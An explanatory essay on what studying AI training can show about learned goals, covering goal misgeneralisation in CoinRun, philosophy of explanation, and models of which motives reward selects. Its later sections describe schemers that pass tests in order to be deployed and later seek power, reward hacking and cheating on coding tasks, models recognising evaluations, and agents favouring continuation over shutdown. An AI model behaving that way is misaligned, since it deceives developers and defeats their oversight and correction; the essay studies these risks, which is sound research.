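# What explanations of AI training can establish about the goals a system learns

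## How training leaves the learned goal open

Developers of modern AI systems choose a network design, training data and a measure of success, then use an automatic process to train the system rather than writing the rules for its behaviour themselves. Training shapes the goals a system learns, but several different goals often fit the data and the measure of success equally well. A system can therefore pass every test its developers ran and still pursue a different goal from the one they intended once conditions change. Much of the debate over the safety of advanced AI depends on what studying training can establish about those goals.

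### What training does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the network's processing units. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. In gradient descent, the standard way to lower the loss, a program works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower it, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Nobody chooses the final values, and they depend partly on chance, through the starting parameters and the order of the data. A number called the random seed fixes those chance choices for a given run.

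Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and picks up broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and the training process adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The score may be based on people's preferences between outputs or on an automatic check of mathematics or code. Researchers call the system the agent, its surroundings the environment, and its way of choosing actions the policy.

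A system trained this way does not necessarily pursue what its developers wanted, because the developers' intention, the training objective and the learned goal can differ. The intention is what the developers hoped for. The training objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. The learned goal is what the trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations that training never covered.

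*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which the training objective differed from what people intended. People rated a policy's attempts to grab a ball with a claw. Because they rewarded what looked like a grasp, training produced a policy that held the claw between the camera and the ball. The learned goal can also differ from the objective, even when the reward is exactly right. In that case, the training scores don't reveal the difference, because the system earns full reward throughout training.

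The word "goal" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a goal is a pattern in behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call a model's behaviour in some setting consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, even if the model doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it. Ngo and colleagues use the stronger sense, in which a policy consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, is an example of how this could work. It has three learned models, which estimate the current state of its surroundings, how actions change that state, and reward. Before acting, it generates many possible action sequences and compares their predicted rewards. If the reward model robustly represents desirable outcomes, those outcomes are goals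 in the stronger sense. Many policies consist of a single network with no separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question how far such policies still plan towards represented goals. Behavioural tests can't settle this on their own, because showing what a network represents requires evidence about its internals.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which presented the first experiments in which a trained agent kept its skills in a new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right.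 Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates many levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few.

During training, Langosco and colleagues kept the coin at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall, and set the reward at 10 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. The agent received only pixels as input. After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, it reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible spot in each level. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This happened across several random seeds.

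Counting coins alone would hide much of this, since a character that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so its behaviour was not quite that of a coin-blind policy. In later reruns, the coin had little or no influence. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude script that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. They suggest that the small difference between agent and script comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent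 jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

A small change to the training levels changed the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting moved coins, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, and the agent went on to collect coins wherever they lay.

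"It learned to go right" was itself only a hypothesis. Every training level ended in a wall, so moving right and moving to the wall produced the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, and it kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions had evidently learned to move right. The critic, a different part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates when the character stood just short of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. One training run had produced two different proxies (things that accompany the reward in training), neither of them the coin.

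### Why the training record does not settle the goal

In every one of the original training levels, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the end of the level earn the same reward, so more training on such levels would not separate them. Researchers call this underspecification, following *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which means that many different models fit the training data or reward equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains underspecification in neural networks by the large sets of parameter settings that all reach a low loss. Some of these settings solve the problem in qualitatively different ways, so they behave alike on the training examples but differently elsewhere. Which solution a training process tends to produce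 depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one solution over another apart from the fit to the data.

A toy case from Shah and colleagues makes the arithmetic visible. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It supposes that she scores a flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights *c*, *s* and *n* that reproduce what she picked. Alice dislikes all three features, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. Twice she has chosen a non-stop night flight over two alternatives with one stop each. Written out and simplified, those choices impose three conditions:

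- 3*c* ≥ *s*
- *n* ≥ *c* + *s*
- *c* + *n* ≥ *s*

Alice's own weights reproduce all her past choices, but so do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe somebody who enjoys expensive flights at night. Alice never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so her record doesn't show whether she likes or dislikes a high price. Given a new list, an assistant with the weights 1, −5 and 2 books the flight she would like least.

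All the weights that pass the three conditions form a set. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the counterpart of this set for reinforcement learning, the set of training-compatible goals. A goal, expressed as a reward function, belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under that function. For CoinRun, the set includes reward functions that favour the coin and reward functions that favour the end of the level. Rewards for states the agent never visited had no effect on what it earned in training, so reshuffling them gives another reward function in the set. Krakovna and Kramar use this fact to prove a theorem about shutdown. A goal's membership in the set shows that it fits the behaviour in training, but not that the system has that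 goal or any goal. Krakovna and Kramar list it as an assumption that the system has a goal.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The system's competence distinguishes this from an ordinary breakdown. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and got a negative score, which was worse than if it had stood still. They found a milder case in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. After ten worked arithmetic examples that required asking the user for two unknown values, they gave it a sum with no unknowns, and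 it would ask for the value of 6 before answering.

The formal definitions set different conditions. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path be more likely if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an unoptimised rule, and that its reward in the new setting be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never specify how low. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally propose to judge this by whether a little further tuning would get the model to do the task. Without this condition, an agent that cannot do what its developers wanted would count as pursuing something else.

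### What later work has found

The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let total reward in a level range from 0 to 1, and let a share α of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α in average reward. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training could end with the proxy-seeking agent. The argument shows only that this outcome is possible, because it leaves out inductive bias.

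Their experiments in three maze games support this. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels kept producing proxy-seeking agents until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary, a second program, pick training levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best attainable. An agent that ignores the true goal does badly on separating levels, so the adversary keeps picking them. In the game where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner, every such method they tried produced the intended behaviour when only 1 per cent of levels in the underlying mix were separating. The strongest version, which used the exact best reward for each level, worked at every non-zero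 share they tested. One that had to estimate the best reward did worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests. The approach also needs a reward that remains correct in the rare levels, and some way for those levels to appear.

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were both at the company Aligned AI, and their colleagues tried to avoid new rewards. Their algorithm used unrewarded levels with moved coins to generate two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could then pick the right one, which supplied the information that the original training levels lacked. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, but this result is hard to weigh because the algorithm is proprietary and was tested on only one game.

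Behaviour outside training can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and some in two with different target objects. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. A single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, although the training did not require such consistency. In agents trained in two stages, features of the first target still had some influence on choices after training on the second.

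Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did. An earlier maze agent showed the opposite preference. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the networks and objects differed, but nobody could have predicted either preference from the rewards.

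For CoinRun, someone with only the training levels and the reward rule could have worked out beforehand that heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level would both earn full reward, and that standing still would earn none. The researchers had to move the coin to find out which of the two goals the agent had learned, and they had to alter the wall to find out whether it was heading for the end of the level or for the wall. Developers of a system that acts in the open world cannot run every such test in advance.

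## Explaining an outcome that could not be predicted

After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, they could explain that the agent still moved right because doing so had earned full reward in every training level. Nobody could have used that explanation to predict the result, because heading for the coin had also earned full reward in every training level. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over whether this kind of explanation is adequate, and their answers set several different standards for explanations of training.

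### Explanation as late prediction

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions in which it occurred. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, because the heat reaches the glass tube first and the tube expands. The mercury then rises, because as it warms it expands much more than the glass. Both changes follow from the laws of heat conduction and expansion and the facts about the thermometer and the water, so anyone who had known these in time could have predicted them. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis, which holds that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether anyone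 already knows that the event occurred.

Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, defended only half of the thesis, that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction. An explanation has to give grounds for expecting the event, either with certainty or with reasonable probability. He left open the other half, that every adequate prediction is also an explanation. A doctor who sees small white spots inside a patient's cheeks, an early sign of measles, can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain the fever. Similarly, somebody who had watched fifty CoinRun agents run past a moved coin could predict that the next one would too, without knowing why.

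Michael Scriven attacked the claim Hempel defended. His best-known counterexample is paresis, a brain disease that only syphilis causes. Only a minority of untreated syphilis patients develop it, so a doctor should predict that a patient with syphilis will not get it. If the patient does get it, Scriven argued, the syphilis still explains it. He made a similar point about evolution. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, quotes his conclusion that the work of evolutionary biology is to explain and not to predict. Kitcher summarises the general complaint behind both examples, which is that people often accept a statement as an explanation although they cannot turn it into a deduction of the event.

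Hempel replied that such explanations are incomplete. If having had syphilis were enough to explain paresis, buying a ticket would be enough to explain winning the Irish sweepstakes, since only ticket holders can win. Another philosopher, Stephen Toulmin, had made a version of the argument about evolution, and Hempel answered it by separating the history of life from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The history records that dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but it explains neither event. The theory doesn't explain why dinosaurs with their particular features appeared. It may help to explain why they died out, but only with many further hypotheses about their surroundings and competitors. Anyone who had those hypotheses beforehand could also have predicted the extinction with some probability.

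Hempel also showed how one might complete an explanation of this kind. Strong ultraviolet radiation gives only some people skin cancer. Suppose that some people are sensitive to radiation and that sensitive people always develop cancer after strong exposure. Exposure and sensitivity together then imply the cancer. If the only way to find out who is sensitive is to see who develops cancer, nobody can predict the cancer, and the only evidence for part of the explanation is the event it explains. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. He did not consider them circular, because a person who asks why something happened already accepts that it did, but he granted that the evidence for them can be weak.

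Explanations of training are often self-evidencing. Suppose somebody explains why the CoinRun agent moved right by saying that the training process favours "move right" over "find the coin". If the only evidence for this claim is that the agent moved right, the explanation rests on the outcome it is meant to explain. Independent evidence could come from training the same kind of network on other tasks in which a fixed direction and a visible object both lead to the reward.

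Hempel's requirement that an explanation be complete is easier to meet for a neural network than for a patient. With the same code, data, hardware and random seed, a training run can in principle repeat exactly, so a full list of these conditions implies the final network. But the only general way to work out which network they imply is to run the training, and that doesn't provide a shorter explanation of why the network turned out as it did.

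By the late 1960s, according to Douglas, most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis. She does not want to revive it, but she thinks they went too far when they stopped connecting explanation with prediction at all. In her view, a scientific explanation should help people make new, testable predictions, which can be about anything the predictor does not yet know, including past events. The CoinRun research meets this standard. Its explanation was that the agent had learned to move right. Nobody could have used this to predict the first result, but it correctly predicted the next one, when the agent could pass through the end wall.

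### Four other standards

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, replaced high probability with statistical relevance. On his account, a factor *C* helps to explain an outcome *B* within a class of cases *A* if it changes the outcome's probability:

P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*)

Untreated syphilis passes this test, because it raises the probability of paresis from zero to some small figure. High probability alone is not enough to explain an outcome. A man who takes contraceptive pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because the same would be true without them.

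For CoinRun, *A* could be all training runs with a given network and algorithm, *B* the outcome that the agent ignores a moved coin, and *C* the fact that the coin never moved during training. To meet Salmon's standard, researchers must compare runs with and without *C*, but they don't have to show that the outcome was probable. The standard's weakness is that a factor can change the odds of an outcome without producing it, when both have a common cause. Salmon later came to think that explanations need causes as well as probabilities.

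Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, drew attention to explanations that leave out the actual course of events. His example is Ronald Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population of 25 males and 75 females produces 150 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average six offspring and the females two. A parent that tends to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren than one that tends to have daughters, and if the tendency is heritable, it will spread until males are no longer scarce. If females are scarce, the advantage runs the other way. Provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, the population moves towards equal numbers from either side. Sober called this an equilibrium explanation. It shows that many different histories would have led to the same result, so it doesn't matter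 which of them took place.

An equilibrium explanation of a learned goal would have to show that training arrives at that goal from almost any starting parameters and with almost any order of the data. The CoinRun agent's skill on the training levels may well have an explanation of this kind, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets the character past the obstacles to the coin. The reward alone doesn't provide such an explanation for the agent's goal. In Fisher's case, any departure from equal numbers creates a pressure back towards them. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that ignored the coin lost no reward, so the reward created no pressure towards the coin. If training nevertheless tends to produce agents that move right, the reason must lie in the network, the algorithm or the levels.

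Other philosophers start from the question rather than the answer. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than some particular alternative. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* uses an example from Sober, whose sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert rather than nothing. If everything on the dessert menu is equally sweet, it does not explain why he orders the tart rather than the ice cream.

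Whether reward explains a learned behavior depends on the alternative it is compared with. Reward explains why the CoinRun agent learned to move right rather than stand still, because moving right earned reward and standing still earned none. It cannot explain why the agent learned to move right rather than head for the coin, because both earned the same reward. An explanation of why one outcome occurred rather than another has to identify a difference between them that affected training, such as how easily the network can detect a coin in the pixels. An account of training that doesn't specify an alternative can seem to explain the learned goal when it explains only why the agent learned something useful.

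On James Woodward's account, one factor explains another if intervening on the first, while leaving other influences on the second alone, would change the second. Rain often follows a falling barometer, so in a sense one can deduce the rain from the reading, but as Douglas remarks, the reading is a poor explanation of the weather. It fails Woodward's test because pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain. Lowering the air pressure would change both the reading and the weather.

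Langosco and colleagues made this kind of intervention when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. The resulting improvement supports the claim that the coin's fixed position helped cause the original agent's behaviour. Moving the coin after training shows what the agent responds to, but not which feature of its training made it respond that way. To find that out, researchers have to change the training and run it again, preferably with several random seeds so that they don't mistake a chance result for an effect of the change. This takes little compute for a platform game but a great deal for a large language model, so developers may have to run the experiment on smaller models and assume that the larger one would respond in the same way.

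### Five kinds of claim

Researchers who disagree about what an explanation of training can establish often have different claims in mind, and each claim needs its own evidence. They may mean that an outcome is possible, that it is ruled out, that it is more likely than another, that it has a stated probability, or that it will occur.

An outcome is possible if the training process can produce it, and one example is enough to prove that it can. Langosco and colleagues showed that training on the original CoinRun levels can produce an agent that ignores the coin. Without an example, we need an argument that the process could produce the outcome. Showing that a goal would have earned full reward is not quite enough, because the network may be unable to represent the goal, or gradient descent may never reach parameters that represent it.

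To rule out an outcome, one has to show that no run of the process will end that way. Standing still earns nothing in CoinRun, but training could still produce an agent that stands still, because training sometimes fails. If a particular agent reliably reached the coin in the training levels, that rules out its standing still in those levels, but it might still do so in a kind of level it has never seen. Repeated runs are weak evidence that an outcome is impossible. If ten runs out of ten produced agents that ignored the coin, the chance of a run producing a coin-seeking agent could still be as high as 26 per cent, since at that rate ten runs would produce no such agent about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

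One can claim that one outcome is more likely than another without giving figures, but the comparison requires a fixed set-up. Training on the original levels appears more likely to produce agents that run past the coin than agents that seek it, since several seeds gave much the same result, as did a different algorithm used by Shah and colleagues. With enough randomly placed coins in the training levels, agents that seek the coin become more likely. The claim that "training favours moving right" is therefore incomplete without specifying the network, algorithm and levels. One can also support such a claim by argument, for example by showing that one solution is simpler, but only with separate evidence that the training process favours simplicity in the relevant sense.

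Estimating the probability of an outcome is harder. It requires either a large sample of runs or a model of the process whose earlier probabilities have proved accurate. One also has to say what the probability is a proportion of. Armstrong and colleagues measured very precisely how often their standard agent got a moved coin, but their figure describes one agent's performance across many levels. Testing that agent on more levels would not give the probability that training produces an agent that wants the coin, because estimating that from a sample requires sampling training runs.

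Finally, one may claim that a particular outcome will occur, for instance that this agent will run past the coin in that level. If the agent already exists, this can be the easiest of the five claims to support, because one can test the agent. Before training, it is usually the hardest, because supporting it requires everything needed to support a probability, plus a reason to think the probability is close to one.

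Hempel's standard requires an explanation to show that the outcome had to happen or was highly probable. In Scriven's example of paresis, we know only that the disease can follow syphilis and never occurs without it. A doctor can act on that knowledge by treating syphilis, even though it doesn't show which patients would have developed paresis.

### Objectives that are probable and predictive

Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI often rely on predicting from a system's objective what it would do in new situations. Rohin Shah, who also worked on goal misgeneralisation, proposed in 2023 that such arguments need a definition of "objective" that is both probable and predictive. A definition is probable if there is good reason to expect trained systems to have an objective in that sense, and predictive if one can use the objective to work out what the system will do in new situations. He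 thought that every definition he examined failed at least one of these tests.

The simplest candidate for a system's objective is the reward function that developers used in training. Any system trained by reinforcement learning has an objective in this sense, but it predicts new behaviour poorly. The CoinRun agent's reward came only from the coin, and a prediction based on that reward would have been wrong.

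A second candidate for the objective is a scoring rule inside the network. Some systems might work by generating plans, using such a rule to score the expected results and choosing the plan with the best score. Somebody who knew the rule could predict a great deal about what the system would do. But Shah saw no strong argument that training a large network produces such a system. He considered the argument that training favours simple solutions and that this kind of search is the simplest. His counterexample is an agent with plenty of general knowledge that receives further training on mazes without loops. It might plan a route to the exit or just follow the left-hand wall, and both are simple. Many systems would qualify under a looser definition, "does something like optimisation towards some goal", but knowing the objective would then be little help in predicting what they will do.

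It is tempting to avoid the question of mechanism and read the objective off the behaviour, much as economists construct a utility function from a person's choices. This runs into an old objection: one can describe any behaviour at all as the pursuit of some goal. For every situation *s* and action *a*, define a reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is the action that the system takes in *s*, and 0 otherwise.

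Whatever the system does, it receives the highest possible reward at every step, and so does a stone, whose only action is to stay where it is.

Every system fits this description, so it passes Shah's test of being probable. It fails Shah's other test, because nobody can fill in *R* for a new situation without already knowing what the system will do there. For example, before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, nobody could have written down the entries for levels with moved coins. Accepting only simple goals, such as "reach the coin", would fix this, because they apply to new levels without new entries. But then the definition would no longer be probable, because there is no strong argument that a deep learning system's behaviour must fit one simple goal in every situation.

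Despite this objection, a claim about a system's goal has content when it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour and somebody commits to it before seeing the behaviour it is meant to predict. Brown and Young's scores for the objects in their mazes meet both conditions, although only for choices between those objects and only for agents that had already finished training. There are far fewer scores than choices they describe, and the scores correctly predicted the choice for most pairs that had not been used to set them, which they would not have done for an agent with erratic preferences.

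The remaining candidate is any goal that fits the system's behaviour in training, which means any goal in the training-compatible goal set. The set contains goals with opposite implications for new situations, but Krakovna and Kramar still tried to derive a prediction from it. They imagine an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. For any goal in the set that favours shutting down, they swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other unfamiliar state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well. It favours carrying on, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. If there are *n* states to swap with, every goal that favours shutting down has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on, and no two goals share a counterpart. At least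 *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour carrying on, or 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

The proof establishes a proportion of goals. To infer from this what a trained agent is likely to do, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. They also assume that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards and cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They present these assumptions as simplifications for later work to relax. The inference depends most on the goals being equally likely, since a training process with a strong inductive bias could almost always pick one of the goals in the minority.

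Shah preferred to stop saying that a system "has an objective" and instead to state how it tended to behave in training, how one expects it to behave in a particular new situation, and why. For CoinRun, one might have written that the agent moves to the right, past obstacles, in every training level and will probably keep doing so when the coin is elsewhere, because nothing in training made it look for the coin. Stating the reason lets readers challenge it. This one supports "might" much better than "probably", since nothing in training made the agent ignore the coin either.

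One reply is that people predict each other's behaviour quite well by attributing goals, so it would be strange to refuse to do the same for a capable AI system, or even for aliens that landed yesterday. Shah accepted the point about people but not the extension. When somebody says that Alice is trying to advance her career, listeners fill in a good deal, for instance that she would not sacrifice everything else to it. They can do so because they have long experience of other people and can consult their own minds. They have neither source of evidence for a new kind of system, though Shah expected that people would gain plenty of experience with future AI systems. His argument was about what anyone could justify at the time, and he thought the risk was still plausible enough to work on.

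### Training goals and training rationales

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, asks developers to commit themselves in more detail by writing a "training story" before they train a system. The story describes how they expect training to go and what sort of model they think it will produce. It needs a training goal, which describes the model they want, and a training rationale, which gives their reasons for expecting training to produce that model. Each has two parts. Hubinger illustrates them with a network that learns to recognise pictures of cats.

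- **Specification of the goal.** The developers describe how the desired model works inside. In the example, it recognises cats by the kinds of visual cue that people use.
- **Desirability of the goal.** They explain why any model that fits this description would do the job safely. A model that only applies visual cues is not an agent that values classifying cats for its own sake and might act in the world to do more of it.
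- **Constraints.** They set out what must be true of any model that the training produces, such as that it fits the training pictures and can run on the chosen network, and check that the desired model satisfies these conditions.
- **Nudges.** They explain why training would favour the desired model over all the others that satisfy the same conditions, for example because it is the simplest.

A story like this is useful partly because it can turn out to be false. Researchers have since found that image networks of this type do not rely on the same cues as people do. Developers who had written only "the network will classify cats correctly" would have had nothing to revise in response to that finding.

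Nobody wrote a training story for the CoinRun agent, but one would have failed to explain why training should produce the intended agent. The goal would have been an agent that finds the coin in the image and goes to it. This goal is desirable because such an agent would get the coin wherever it was, and it satisfies the constraints because the agent would earn full reward on the training levels. But the original set-up gave the developers no reason to expect training to produce this agent rather than one that simply moves right. Placing some coins at random fixes the story because an agent that ignores the coin no longer earns full reward, and so no longer satisfies the constraints.

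The parts of a training story require different kinds of claims. Desirability is hard to establish because developers have to show that no model fitting their description would be unsafe, which is almost impossible if the description is vague. For example, a critic tried to write a training story for a proposal to train agents in environments that reward cooperation. The critic found that nobody had described an internal process that would keep such an agent cooperative in new situations, so there was no definite goal for a rationale to support. Constraints can rule out models that do badly in training. Developers also have to show that the nudges make the desired model more likely than the alternatives, and very likely if the system is dangerous.

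Hubinger also asks what happens if part of a story is wrong. A small error in the rationale might produce a model that is slightly less useful than planned, or one that works against its developers. A story deserves more trust if its errors would have mild consequences. He also asks whether the desired model would be capable enough to compete with other systems and whether the training would be affordable.

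Some rationales are easier to check than others. An argument from inductive bias has to be right before training begins, because it includes no way to check during training whether the process is heading toward the intended model. Hubinger is more hopeful about tools for inspecting a network's internals, which could provide that check. One proposal that relies on them is to train a network purely to predict a large body of data, then study the network for knowledge that people can use. Its training goal is a model that predicts without pursuing anything. But the data describe people who plan, and a network that learns to predict them may learn to plan too. Developers would use the inspection tools to look for planning and discard any network in which they found it. If the tools are imperfect, the remaining networks may include some that plan in ways the tools cannot detect.

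## What reward selects for

Developers who expect training to produce a particular goal usually argue that pursuing that goal earns reward. In CoinRun, this argument could not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. In late 2025, Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the argument into a general model in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Researchers can use the model to work out which motives a reward favours, and these include some that are very different from one another.

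### How a motive gains influence

In the model, a system's behaviour is the joint product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish that appears in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the system does. Mallen suggests that one could estimate it by disabling the pattern and measuring how far the probabilities of the system's actions shift. A pattern is selected when it gains influence. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that made the robot reach.

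Mallen calls a pattern a motivation, or an "X-seeker", if it favours actions that the system expects to lead to some result X. X can be a distant outcome or something as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. The term describes how the system responds to its situation and doesn't imply that the network has a separate part for each motive. Mallen accepts that any behaviour fits this description, so Mallen's model makes predictions only when combined with a claim about which motives gain influence.

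Mallen makes that claim with a causal graph. His example is a system that learns to write code. Its reward on each task is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the output. In simplified form, the graph runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences

Deployment is the period in which the system does useful work, inside or outside the company. To estimate how strongly training selects a pattern, one works out which actions the pattern would produce, then follows the arrows on the graph to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment. Mallen's rule, that seeking correlates of selection is itself selected for, gives a shortcut for motives. If a motive is to pursue X, one finds X on the graph. If X causes selection or results from it, a system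 that pursues X competently will tend to act in ways that get the motive selected.

For training to select a motive to increase X, X must stay correlated with reward when the system tries to increase it. Suppose a system wants a high number in the log file where the company records rewards. If it edits the file, the training process still uses the original reward, so the edit does not reinforce the motive. If it cannot edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward. Whether training selects this motive therefore depends on whether the system can edit the file.

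### Different motives, the same reward

Three kinds of motive are fittest on this graph. A reward-seeker pursues reward for its own sake. It belongs to a wider class that Mallen calls fitness-seekers, which pursue their own influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. A schemer wants something it can get only after training, such as long-term power to pursue some other goal, so it earns reward in order to be deployed. A mixture of narrow motives, which Mallen calls a kludge, might combine a desire to pass whatever tests are present with a desire to please the reward model. Each motive only has to correlate with reward in the situations where it operates. Anthropic researchers have trained a model that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in ordinary conversation.

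The motive that developers intend can do worse than all of these if the reward contains errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 coding tasks come with a faulty test, which passes only if the code gives a wrong answer. A system that simply tries to write correct code passes 980 tests. A system with any of the other motives can notice what the faulty tests require and pass all 1,000. The motives come apart in other situations:

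| Main motive | A faulty test in training | A credible offer of high reward for doing harm | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Gives the wrong answer | Accepts | Probably keeps following nearby incentives |
| Long-term power (scheming) | Gives the wrong answer | Probably declines, to protect its chance of deployment | Tries to gain power |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Gives the wrong answer | Depends on the motives | Depends on the motives, and may resemble training |
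| Doing what the developers intend | Writes correct code and fails | Declines | Does what the developers intend |

In a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen applies this to reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its developers did not want, such as by writing code that recognises the tests. He complains that people often treat the behaviour as if it revealed the motive. A capable system that wants reward for its own sake would look for new ways to get it, and might eventually manipulate people or take control from them. A system with a collection of habits that earned reward in training is much less likely to try strategies unlike any it has used before.

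Reward is only half of Mallen's model. The other half is what he calls implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes a motive more or less likely to emerge. He compares the combination loosely to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. One can write the comparison as odds:

odds of motive A over motive B = (fitness of A ÷ fitness of B) × (prior odds of A over B)

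If A and B earn the same reward in every training situation, the first factor is 1 and the odds depend entirely on the priors. These include what pretraining has taught the network, its inductive bias and, more controversially, the number of possible goals that would lead to scheming. Mallen also considers speed. A schemer has to reason from a distant goal to the need for reward, which takes longer than wanting the reward directly, and acting from habit is faster than either.

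The priors can also outweigh a difference in reward, because training stops well short of the best possible behaviour. Mallen thinks many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. The 20 lost tests in the example are therefore evidence against the intended motive, but they don't rule it out.

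### How developers' tests change the selection

Before deciding whether to deploy a model, companies run tests that played no part in the reward, talk to the model, and perhaps inspect its internals. If they dislike what they find, they change the training. In Mallen's graph, this adds a route by which behaviour affects influence in deployment. A strict reward-seeker is then no longer among the fittest, because it would reveal itself by accepting a credible offer of reward for doing something harmful.

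The same tests can favour a schemer, because it wants to be deployed and so has a reason to pass them. But a schemer that cannot distinguish a test from a real opportunity to seize power may try to seize it while developers are watching, or refuse so many opportunities that it achieves little. Developers who repeatedly retrain a model until it passes can also end up with one that has learned to recognise tests. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

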